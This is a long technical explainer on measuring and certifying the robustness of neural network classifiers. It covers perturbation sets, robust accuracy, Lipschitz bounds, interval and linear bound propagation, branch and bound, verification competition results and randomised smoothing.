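# Robustness of large neural networks to variation: how it is measured and how design choices change it

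## What does it mean for a learned model to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps working when its inputs or conditions of use differ from those in training and testing. A good test score does not guarantee robustness. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists in diagnosing diabetic eye disease but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the retinal photographs because the lighting was poor. In another of their examples, someone deliberately adds noise too faint to see to a picture of a mole, and a model reports a malignant tumour with high confidence.

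The word "robustness" covers both failures, although testing a model under poor lighting would not show how it handles hidden noise. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues summarised around 370 papers and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. The general definition they report is insensitivity to errors in the model's own parameters, which, taken literally, covers neither the clinic failure nor the mole failure.

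A neural network is, mathematically, a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write a large language model in just this way, as a function from text to text. For an image classifier the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a class. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, give the usual layered form:

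$$f(x) = W_L\,\rho(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1 x)\cdots))$$

Each $W_l$ multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, and $\rho$ is a fixed function, typically $\max(0,t)$, applied to each number separately. Depth is the number of layers, $L$. Width is the number of units in each hidden layer, which is how many numbers the layer passes to the next. Two neighbouring hidden layers of $n$ units have $n^2$ weights between them, so doubling the width of a deep network roughly quadruples its number of weights. "Wide" is also used more loosely to describe large models in general. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. With two classes, the classifier can instead give a single score, whose sign determines the prediction.

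### What a robustness claim has to name

Nothing is robust full stop. In Freiesleben and Grote's account a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if changes to the modifier within a stated domain $D$ move the target by no more than a stated tolerance $\alpha$:

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

Here $do(M=m)$ means setting the modifier to $m$, and $d$ measures how far the target moves. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, also include a domain and a tolerance in their definition, and both pairs of authors say that a model for clinical decisions must have a much lower tolerance than a spam filter.

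For a network, the domain is usually a perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of an input that the claim covers. The most common choice is a ball $B(x,\epsilon)$, the set of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tocchetti and colleagues list the standard ways to measure this distance: $L_0$ counts how many coordinates differ, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one coordinate. When the concern is a change of surroundings, the domain is instead a family of environments. An environment is a set of conditions, such as a hospital, a camera or a user population, that determines a distribution of inputs and outcomes.

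A robustness claim must also specify which quantity should stay stable. This could be the correctness of the answer, the answer itself (right or wrong), or the raw scores behind it. Accuracy is the usual choice when the distribution changes, though *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that this choice lacks a theoretical justification.

That leaves the quantifier. Freiesleben and Grote's formula has "for all" built in, and not everyone wants to keep it.

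### Four quantifiers

Write $h(x)$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one, $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The worst-case error rate counts an input as a failure if any perturbation at all makes the model err:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

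Robust accuracy is one minus this number. An adversarial example is a member of the perturbation set that makes the model err and that someone found by searching. These searches, called attacks, can miss perturbations that cause errors, so they give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. A proof, where one exists, gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

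The average-case error rate draws the perturbation at random from some distribution $r$ over $\Delta$, for instance the uniform one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed something in between. They count an input as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations cause an error:

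$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[h(x+\delta)\neq y] > \rho\big]\Big]$$

The argument for this criterion is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the loss in ordinary accuracy from worst-case training. Even at $\rho=0$, the criterion is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness, because it ignores any set of bad points that has zero probability under $r$.

All three formulas keep the distribution of the original inputs fixed. Distributionally robust optimisation, the subject of a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, lets the distribution itself vary over a family $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set, and judges a decision by the worst member:

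$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\big]$$

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the common choices for the family of distributions. Some families contain every distribution within a set distance of a reference, measured either by how much probability must move and how far (Wasserstein distance) or by a divergence. Others fix the mean, or the mean and covariance, and let everything else vary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst-case criterion is a special case in which the family contains every distribution reachable by shifting each input within its own perturbation set. A family can also include changes that small shifts to individual inputs would not produce, such as a move to a clinic whose patients are twenty years older.

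The right quantifier depends on how the perturbation is chosen. Against an attacker it has to be the worst case, because an attacker can search for rare failures. For sensor noise, the worst case seems needlessly strict. The average, however, hides how errors are distributed across inputs. An average error of 4% could mean that every input fails on 4% of its perturbation set, or that 4% of inputs fail on every perturbation and the rest never fail. With $\rho=0.05$, the probabilistic error rate is 0% in the first case and 4% in the second.

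### One linear classifier, several verdicts

The simplest classifier shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Let the score be $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and the prediction its sign, so that the decision boundary is the set of points where $w\cdot x+b=0$. For any point $z$ on the boundary, $w\cdot(x-z)=w\cdot x+b$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|w\cdot(x-z)|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|x-z\|$, so no boundary point can be nearer to $x$ than

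$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

and the point $z = x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$ lies at exactly that distance.

For $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and the input $x=(2,1)$, with true class $+1$, the score is $6+4-5=5$. The norm of $w$ is also 5, so the distance to the boundary is $5/5=1$. The nearest boundary point is $(1.4,\,0.2)$.

Now let the perturbation set be a disc of radius 1.2 around $x$. The boundary cuts off a cap of the disc, so the input fails the worst-case test. The cap takes up about 4% of the disc's area, so a random perturbation leaves the answer correct about 96% of the time. The input passes the probabilistic test at $\rho=0.05$ and fails it at $\rho=0.01$.

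In two dimensions, a tester who tried a hundred random perturbations would probably notice the problem. Suppose instead that $x$ has 3,072 coordinates, as a 32 by 32 pixel colour image does, while the distance stays at 1 and the radius at 1.2. A random perturbation is now spread over thousands of directions that have no effect on the score, and its component along $w$ has a standard deviation of about 0.022. To cross the boundary, that component would have to be about 46 standard deviations from its mean. Random testing would find no errors in any practical number of trials, but an attacker who knows $w$ could cross the boundary in a single step.

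How far away the boundary is also depends on the choice of distance. Under $L_\infty$, where every coordinate may move by the same amount $t$, the score in the two-dimensional example can fall by $(3+4)t$, so the boundary is only $5/7\approx 0.71$ away.

In this example, the distance to the boundary also determines the probability of error, but only because the boundary is straight and the noise is the same in every direction. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates points that are equally far from a boundary but differ in their risk of error, because the boundary curves differently near them or the noise is larger in some directions than in others.

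Neural networks, like linear models, can have high test accuracy without being stable. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that for large families of well-behaved data distributions, a network can have zero training and validation error and still be unstable under almost any small perturbation on nearly half of the data. A stable network with the same architecture and equally low loss also exists, so the ordinary loss can't be used to distinguish the two. Their weights can be arbitrarily close.

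### Correct and stable

An input is robustly correct exactly when two things hold: the model classifies it correctly, and the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, wrote this down as an intersection of sets:

$$\{\text{robust}\} = \{\text{correct}\}\cap\{\text{stable}\}$$

Because $x$ belongs to the set, every point in the set gets the label $y$ exactly when $x$ gets $y$ and the prediction is the same across the set. Wu and colleagues call the share of inputs with stable predictions, whether correct or not, perturbation stability.

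The split is trivial as logic, but it affects how one reads results, because the two parts can move in opposite directions. Here are two models with invented figures:

| Of 100 inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 55 | 65 |
| Correct, unstable | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong, stable | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong, unstable | 5 | 5 |

Robust accuracy rises from 55% for model A to 65% for model B, while perturbation stability falls from 80% to 75%. Model B is more accurate under attack only because it classifies more unperturbed inputs correctly. High stability alone is easy to achieve. As Wu and colleagues observe, an untrained network that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable, but with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy would be 10%.

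### Lipschitz constant and class stability

Robust accuracy depends on a chosen $\epsilon$. Two other measures do without one. The Lipschitz constant of a score $s$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|s(x)-s(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is global if it is taken over all inputs and local if it is taken over a small region, such as $B(x,\epsilon)$. For a differentiable score, the local constant on such a ball equals the largest size of the gradient there. The gradient of a linear score is $w$ everywhere, so the classifier above has $L=5$.

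A small $L$ is useful because a perturbation of size $r$ changes the score by at most $Lr$, so the sign cannot flip within a distance of $|s(x)|/L$. In the linear example, this formula gives the exact distance to the nearest sign flip, $5/5=1$. For a deep network, it gives a lower bound on that distance, often a loose one. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) gives the version for many classes, which replaces $|s(x)|$ with the gap between the top two scores.

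However, one can learn little about a classifier from $L$ alone. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 1,000 raises the Lipschitz constant to 5,000 but leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged. Liu and Hansen make the same point with labels. If two well-separated classes are numbered 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1, the constant grows a thousandfold, although the classification problem is the same. If the classes touch, the predicted label jumps at the boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite for every classifier that predicts more than one label.

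Class stability, which Liu and Hansen introduced to get round this, measures distance in the input space. In the form that von Berg and colleagues use, it is the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction:

$$S(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\inf\{\|x-z\| : h(z)\neq h(x)\}\big]$$

Rescaling a model's scores doesn't change its class stability, because the formula uses only the model's predictions. Liu and Hansen originally defined class stability as an integral over the whole domain, while von Berg and colleagues use an average over the data, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. For example, a step function on $[-1,1]$ that switches class at 0 has class stability 1 as an integral and 1/2 as an average over evenly spread inputs.

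Moving that step to $-1/2$ raises the integral to 5/4, whatever the true labels are. Like perturbation stability, then, class stability does not measure whether the predictions are right. It is also a mean, so it can hide how much the distances vary. If half the inputs lie 0.1 from the boundary and half lie 1.9 from it, class stability is 1, the same as if all of them lay at distance 1. But at $\epsilon=0.5$, perturbation stability is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) adds that some inputs are naturally nearer the boundary because they are harder or less typical, so the mean depends partly on which samples the tester drew.

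### Training for stability

Since low loss does not secure stability, adversarial training puts a price on instability directly. Wu and colleagues give the general objective over $N$ training examples, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\hat{x}_i\in B(x_i,\epsilon)}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta;\hat{x}_i,y_i)-\mathcal{L}(\theta;x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

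The first term is the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers. The second is the largest increase in loss anywhere in the perturbation set, multiplied by the robustness weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training. At $\lambda=0.5$ the clean input and its worst perturbed version count equally, and at $\lambda=1$ the ordinary loss cancels, leaving only the loss at the worst point. The increase in loss is at most $\epsilon$ times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is why research on adversarial training often becomes research on that constant.

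For a linear score, the maximum has a formula. The worst perturbation lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, which in the example is $1.2\times 5=6$, so the score falls from 5 to $-1$. Deep networks have no such formula, so training relies on an attack to find a bad point. If the attack misses the worst point, the penalty is too small.

### When the environment changes

A perturbation set specifies how a single input may be changed. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. How a model can handle a shift depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

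Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation from input to outcome, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of traffic-sign photographs from a place where it rarely snows, followed by pictures of the same signs in heavy snow. The right answers have not changed, so a perfect classifier would still label every sign correctly. Real classifiers usually lose accuracy, and researchers use the term effective robustness when a classifier loses less than they would expect from its accuracy before the shift.

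Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose that 90% of infected people and 5% of healthy people cough. When 1% of the population is infected, about 15% of those who cough are infected. If an epidemic raises the prevalence to 20% and the coughing rates stay the same, about 82% are. A model that learned the old odds would still estimate 15%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities by Bayes' rule without retraining.

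Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome that changes in the frequencies of inputs or outcomes alone cannot explain. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a dry cough and a loss of smell, clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, were less common with the variants of late 2022. This is concept shift in the sense used here because the symptoms of infected people changed, though Freiesleben and Grote classify it as label shift. The same symptoms called for different estimates of the chance of infection in 2020 and 2022, and a fixed model that receives only the symptoms cannot give both.

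## How can robustness around a single input be proved?

A certificate of robustness for an input $x$ is a proof that the prediction stays the same at every point of the perturbation set around $x$, whereas an attack checks only some of those points. The proof must show that the score keeps its sign if the classifier has one score, or that the predicted class's score stays above all the others if there are several classes.

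The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one score, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ stands for $\max(0,t)$:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad f=h_1-h_2$$

At $x=(1,\,0.5)$ the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so $f=1$ and the predicted class is positive. If each coordinate can move by up to $\epsilon$, the possible inputs form a square. While both hidden units are positive, $f=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. If $x_1-x_2$ turns negative, $h_2$ is 0 and $f$ equals $x_1+x_2$, which stays above zero in any square with $\epsilon$ below 0.75. The score therefore stays positive until $x_2$ reaches 0, which first happens at $\epsilon=0.5$, the true limit. The methods differ in how much of that range can be proved with them.

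### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound

A score with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change sign within a distance of $|f(x)|/L$. Finding $L$ for a deep network is hard, but any upper bound on it also gives a valid, if smaller, certified radius. The easiest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' separate norms. In the example, each hidden unit adds or subtracts two inputs, so it moves by at most $2\epsilon$. ReLU never enlarges a difference. The last layer subtracts one hidden unit from another, so the score moves by at most $4\epsilon$. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is $1/4=0.25$, half the true limit.

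All of the lost precision comes from the multiplication. The gradient of $f$ is $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ or $(0,0)$, depending on which hidden units are positive, so the true Lipschitz constant under this distance measure is 2, and the margin divided by 2 is exactly 0.5. The product would be right only if a single change to the input could lower $h_1$ by $2\epsilon$ and raise $h_2$ by $2\epsilon$. That is impossible because the first requires $x_1$ to fall and the second requires it to rise.

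The certificate also depends on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distance, each layer of this network has norm $\sqrt{2}$, the product is 2, and the certificate of 0.5 is exact for discs. A square of half-width $\epsilon$ fits inside a disc of radius $\epsilon\sqrt{2}$, so the same certificate covers squares up to a half-width of about 0.35, which is better than the 0.25 obtained with the square's own norm. The result is better here because the first layer happens to stretch all directions equally. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, in general, Lipschitz constraints "compound pessimistically across layers". Some architectures use layers designed to keep the product of the norms small.

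### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs before the ReLU have midpoints $Wm+b$ and half-widths $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to both ends of each interval gives the bounds after the ReLU. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

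In the example, $h_1$ is at least $1.5-2\epsilon$ and $h_2$ is at most $0.5+2\epsilon$. The score is therefore at least $1-4\epsilon$, so it is positive for $\epsilon$ below 0.25, the same threshold that the product of norms gave.

The result is a valid proof because the interval at each step contains every value the unit can take. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that if an enclosing box or other simple shape satisfies a property, so does the network. The network can also satisfy a property that the enclosing shape does not. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the interval bound is $-0.2$, although the lowest score anywhere in the square is 0.4. The bound combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=1.3$. The calculation allows this impossible combination because representing the hidden units as two separate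 intervals discards the fact that they share an input.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with linear expressions instead of two numbers. CROWN, introduced in 2018 and now a family of methods, works backwards from the score, replacing each unit with its linear bound until only the inputs remain.

Take $\epsilon=0.4$. The quantity $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, so $h_1$ is always active and equals $x_1+x_2$. The quantity $x_1-x_2$ lies between $-0.3$ and 1.3, so $h_2$ may be active or not. Verification researchers call such a unit unstable. Because $h_2$ enters the score with a minus sign, a lower bound on $f$ needs an upper bound on $h_2$. The best straight one is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range:

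$$h_2\le \tfrac{1.3}{1.6}\,(x_1-x_2+0.3)$$

Substituting both expressions into $f=h_1-h_2$ gives

$$f\;\ge\;0.1875\,x_1+1.8125\,x_2-0.24375$$

A linear function takes its minimum over a square at a corner, here $(0.6,\,0.1)$, where the right-hand side is 0.05. That is positive, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 0.2, and the difference of 0.15 is the gap between the chord and the ReLU at that corner. Interval bounds would have given $-0.6$.

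Below $\epsilon=0.25$, both units are stable and the linear bound is exact. For larger $\epsilon$, the same steps give a lower bound of $1.25-3\epsilon$, so linear relaxation proves that the score is positive for $\epsilon$ up to $5/12\approx0.417$.

An unstable unit with a plus sign would need a line below the ReLU instead. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, where $z$ is the unit's value before the ReLU. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. Other tools use zonotopes, shapes made of a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between $-1$ and 1. A zonotope also records which units depend on the same input, and with the standard enclosure of an unstable ReLU it gives the same 0.417 in this example.

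### Splitting into cases

At $\epsilon=0.45$ the linear bound is $-0.1$, which is too loose to show whether the network is robust. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases at the unstable unit. If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, then $h_2=x_1-x_2$, the score is $2x_2$, and its minimum is 0.1. If $x_1-x_2<0$, then $h_2=0$, the score is $x_1+x_2$, and its minimum is at least 0.6. The two cases cover the whole square and the score is positive in both, so robustness is proved. The same split proves robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5. At $\epsilon=0.6$ the first case has a negative minimum, and the point $(1,\,-0.1)$, where $f=-0.2$, is a counterexample.

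A real verifier repeats this, bounding the score in each branch, discarding the branches with a positive bound, and splitting the rest on another unstable unit. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on the remaining part of the perturbation set, and linear programming finds the exact minimum score. So, given enough time, the method always proves the claim or finds a counterexample. However, $k$ unstable units can produce $2^k$ branches. When a network has few inputs, verifiers often split the input region instead.

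β-CROWN feeds the conditions that define a branch back into the linear bounds, which makes the bounds tighter and lets the tool discard more branches early. Graphics processors can evaluate many branches at once. α,β-CROWN, a tool from the University of Illinois and several partner institutions, combines these pieces.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

No known method avoids the explosion in every case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

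The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose one wants to know whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", a standard NP-hard problem called 3-SAT. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. For this clause, add the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$$

It equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for all other assignments. For each variable, another term, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$, rules out values between true and false, because it is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms, $f$, is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs form an assignment that satisfies every clause. So $f$ is positive throughout the box $[0,1]^v$ if and only if the puzzle has no solution. The box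 is an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around its centre, and the network has only one hidden unit per clause and two per variable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built on an encoding of this size, which adapts an idea from Reluplex, a verifier published in 2017. The set contains 100 puzzles with known answers and between 2 and 100 variables. Four of the competing tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network of moderate size can still be easy to verify.

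### Why the bounds loosen with depth and width

The matrix in the example, $W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$, shows how interval bounds become looser with depth. Applying it twice doubles every input, so a change of $\epsilon$ becomes $2\epsilon$. Interval bounds double the width at each layer and give $4\epsilon$. After twenty such layers, with offsets large enough to keep all the units active, the true change is $1{,}024\,\epsilon$ and the interval bound is about a million $\epsilon$, which is 1,024 times too wide. The product of layer norms is too large by the same factor.

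Wider layers make interval bounds looser because more terms can cancel. A unit with $n$ random weights adds up $n$ contributions of mixed sign. An interval bound adds their absolute values, so it grows like $n$, while the real sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. With random Gaussian weights and no ReLUs, each layer after the first multiplies the overestimate by about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, which is 8 at width 100 and 80 at width 10,000. The overestimate therefore grows as a power of the width but exponentially with depth.

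Linear bounds avoid this loss, but each unstable unit adds an error, like the gap under the chord. A wider layer has more units that can be unstable, and in a deep network the accumulated errors widen the ranges of later units, which makes more of them unstable. Linear bounds can also be looser than interval bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that CROWN's bounds were tighter than interval bounds on small models but looser on an attention layer of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

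These results depend on how a network's weights are arranged as well as on the function it computes. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2)$ agrees with $f$ wherever both of $f$'s hidden units are active, and plain intervals give its exact limit of 0.5. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network as an equivalent one with more unstable units. A proof may therefore fail because of how the weights are arranged, even when the network's predictions are robust.

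### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Certified training exploits that freedom. Where adversarial training penalises the loss at a point that an attack has found, certified training penalises an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, usually computed with intervals. Gradient descent then has a reason to find weights for which the bound is tight as well as weights that give stable predictions. A pure interval loss restricts the network severely, so newer methods mix the two. MTL-IBP, for instance, uses

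$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

with a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition, using ordinary and widened versions of a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7). He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves stable. The last column is the sum of certified accuracy and the share of timeouts, because an image on which the verifier ran out of time may or may not be robust.

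| Data and $L_\infty$ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
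| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of them correctly. Making a network provably robust therefore lowers its accuracy substantially. Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by another 26 points, and only about a third of the images could be certified at the larger radius.

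We cannot tell from these runs which version is more robust, because the possible ranges of the wide and narrow networks overlap in all three pairs. At 2/255 the wide network looks almost six points less robust, but its timeouts more than doubled, and its possible range contains the narrower network's whole range. In these runs, widening did make the proofs harder at the two smaller radii.

Widening seems to help when training with a pure interval loss. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) trained the same type of network at 0.5 to 16 times its normal width. As width increased, the bounds gradually loosened, but certified accuracy on the training set kept rising, by less each time. The paper also found that widening needed less regularisation to offset the looseness than deepening did, which fits with looseness growing as a power of width but exponentially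 with depth. My best guess is that Kaulen's result differs because the mixed loss relies on branch and bound to finish the proof, and extra units hurt at that step.

### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. In the 2026 edition, thirteen tools faced 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems, compared with 24 in 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The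 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The 94% is a poor guide to what is feasible on large networks. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs one attack and then linear bounds without any branching, settled 46% of the track. The results for α,β-CROWN on individual sets say more:

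| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

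Parameter count alone predicts little about whether a proof will succeed. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters and were much harder. They contain softmax functions as well as ReLUs, and every pixel may change by 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had also removed the images that simple linear bounds could already handle.

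Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed images with known adversarial examples, so the set is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT also incurred penalties on 10 problems elsewhere. Its result needs independent confirmation before anyone considers the transformer problems solved.

Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on how a machine runs the network. The competition's 2026 rules settle such cases with one reference program, but this does not settle them for other hardware.

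Deployed models are far larger than VGG-16. The largest version of Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many. Verifiers struggle with much smaller models. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV both ran out of memory on large networks that label every pixel of an image. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers do not yet scale to full language models, and they analysed models of up to about 2 billion parameters one layer at a time.

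### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit by never looking inside the network. It needs only the ability to run the classifier $h$ many times on noisy copies of the input. From $h$ it builds a new classifier:

$$g(x)=\text{the class that } h(x+\eta) \text{ returns most often},\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose there are two classes and $h$ returns class $A$ with probability $p>1/2$ on noisy copies of $x$. An attacker who shifts the input by $\delta$ shifts the centre of the noisy copies by the same amount. A proof of robustness must bound how far this can lower $p$, whatever the shape of the region where $h$ returns $A$.

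Compare the density of the noise after the shift with its density before. At a point $z$ the ratio is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it increases with that distance. Among all regions with probability $p$ before the shift, the one that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points with the smallest ratios. These points form a half-space, the set of points less than some distance $t$ from $x$ along $\delta$. Any other region with the same initial probability has some points with higher ratios in place of these, so it keeps more probability after the shift.

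Along $\delta$ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, so that $t=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift, the probability of the half-space is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above $1/2$, and $g$ keeps returning $A$, as long as

$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. For the small network $f$ at $(1,\,0.5)$, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ leaves the score positive about 97.7% of the time, so the radius is about $0.25\times2=0.5$, the true Euclidean distance to the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the guarantee is tight. Nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because $h$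 might be a linear classifier whose region is the half-space.

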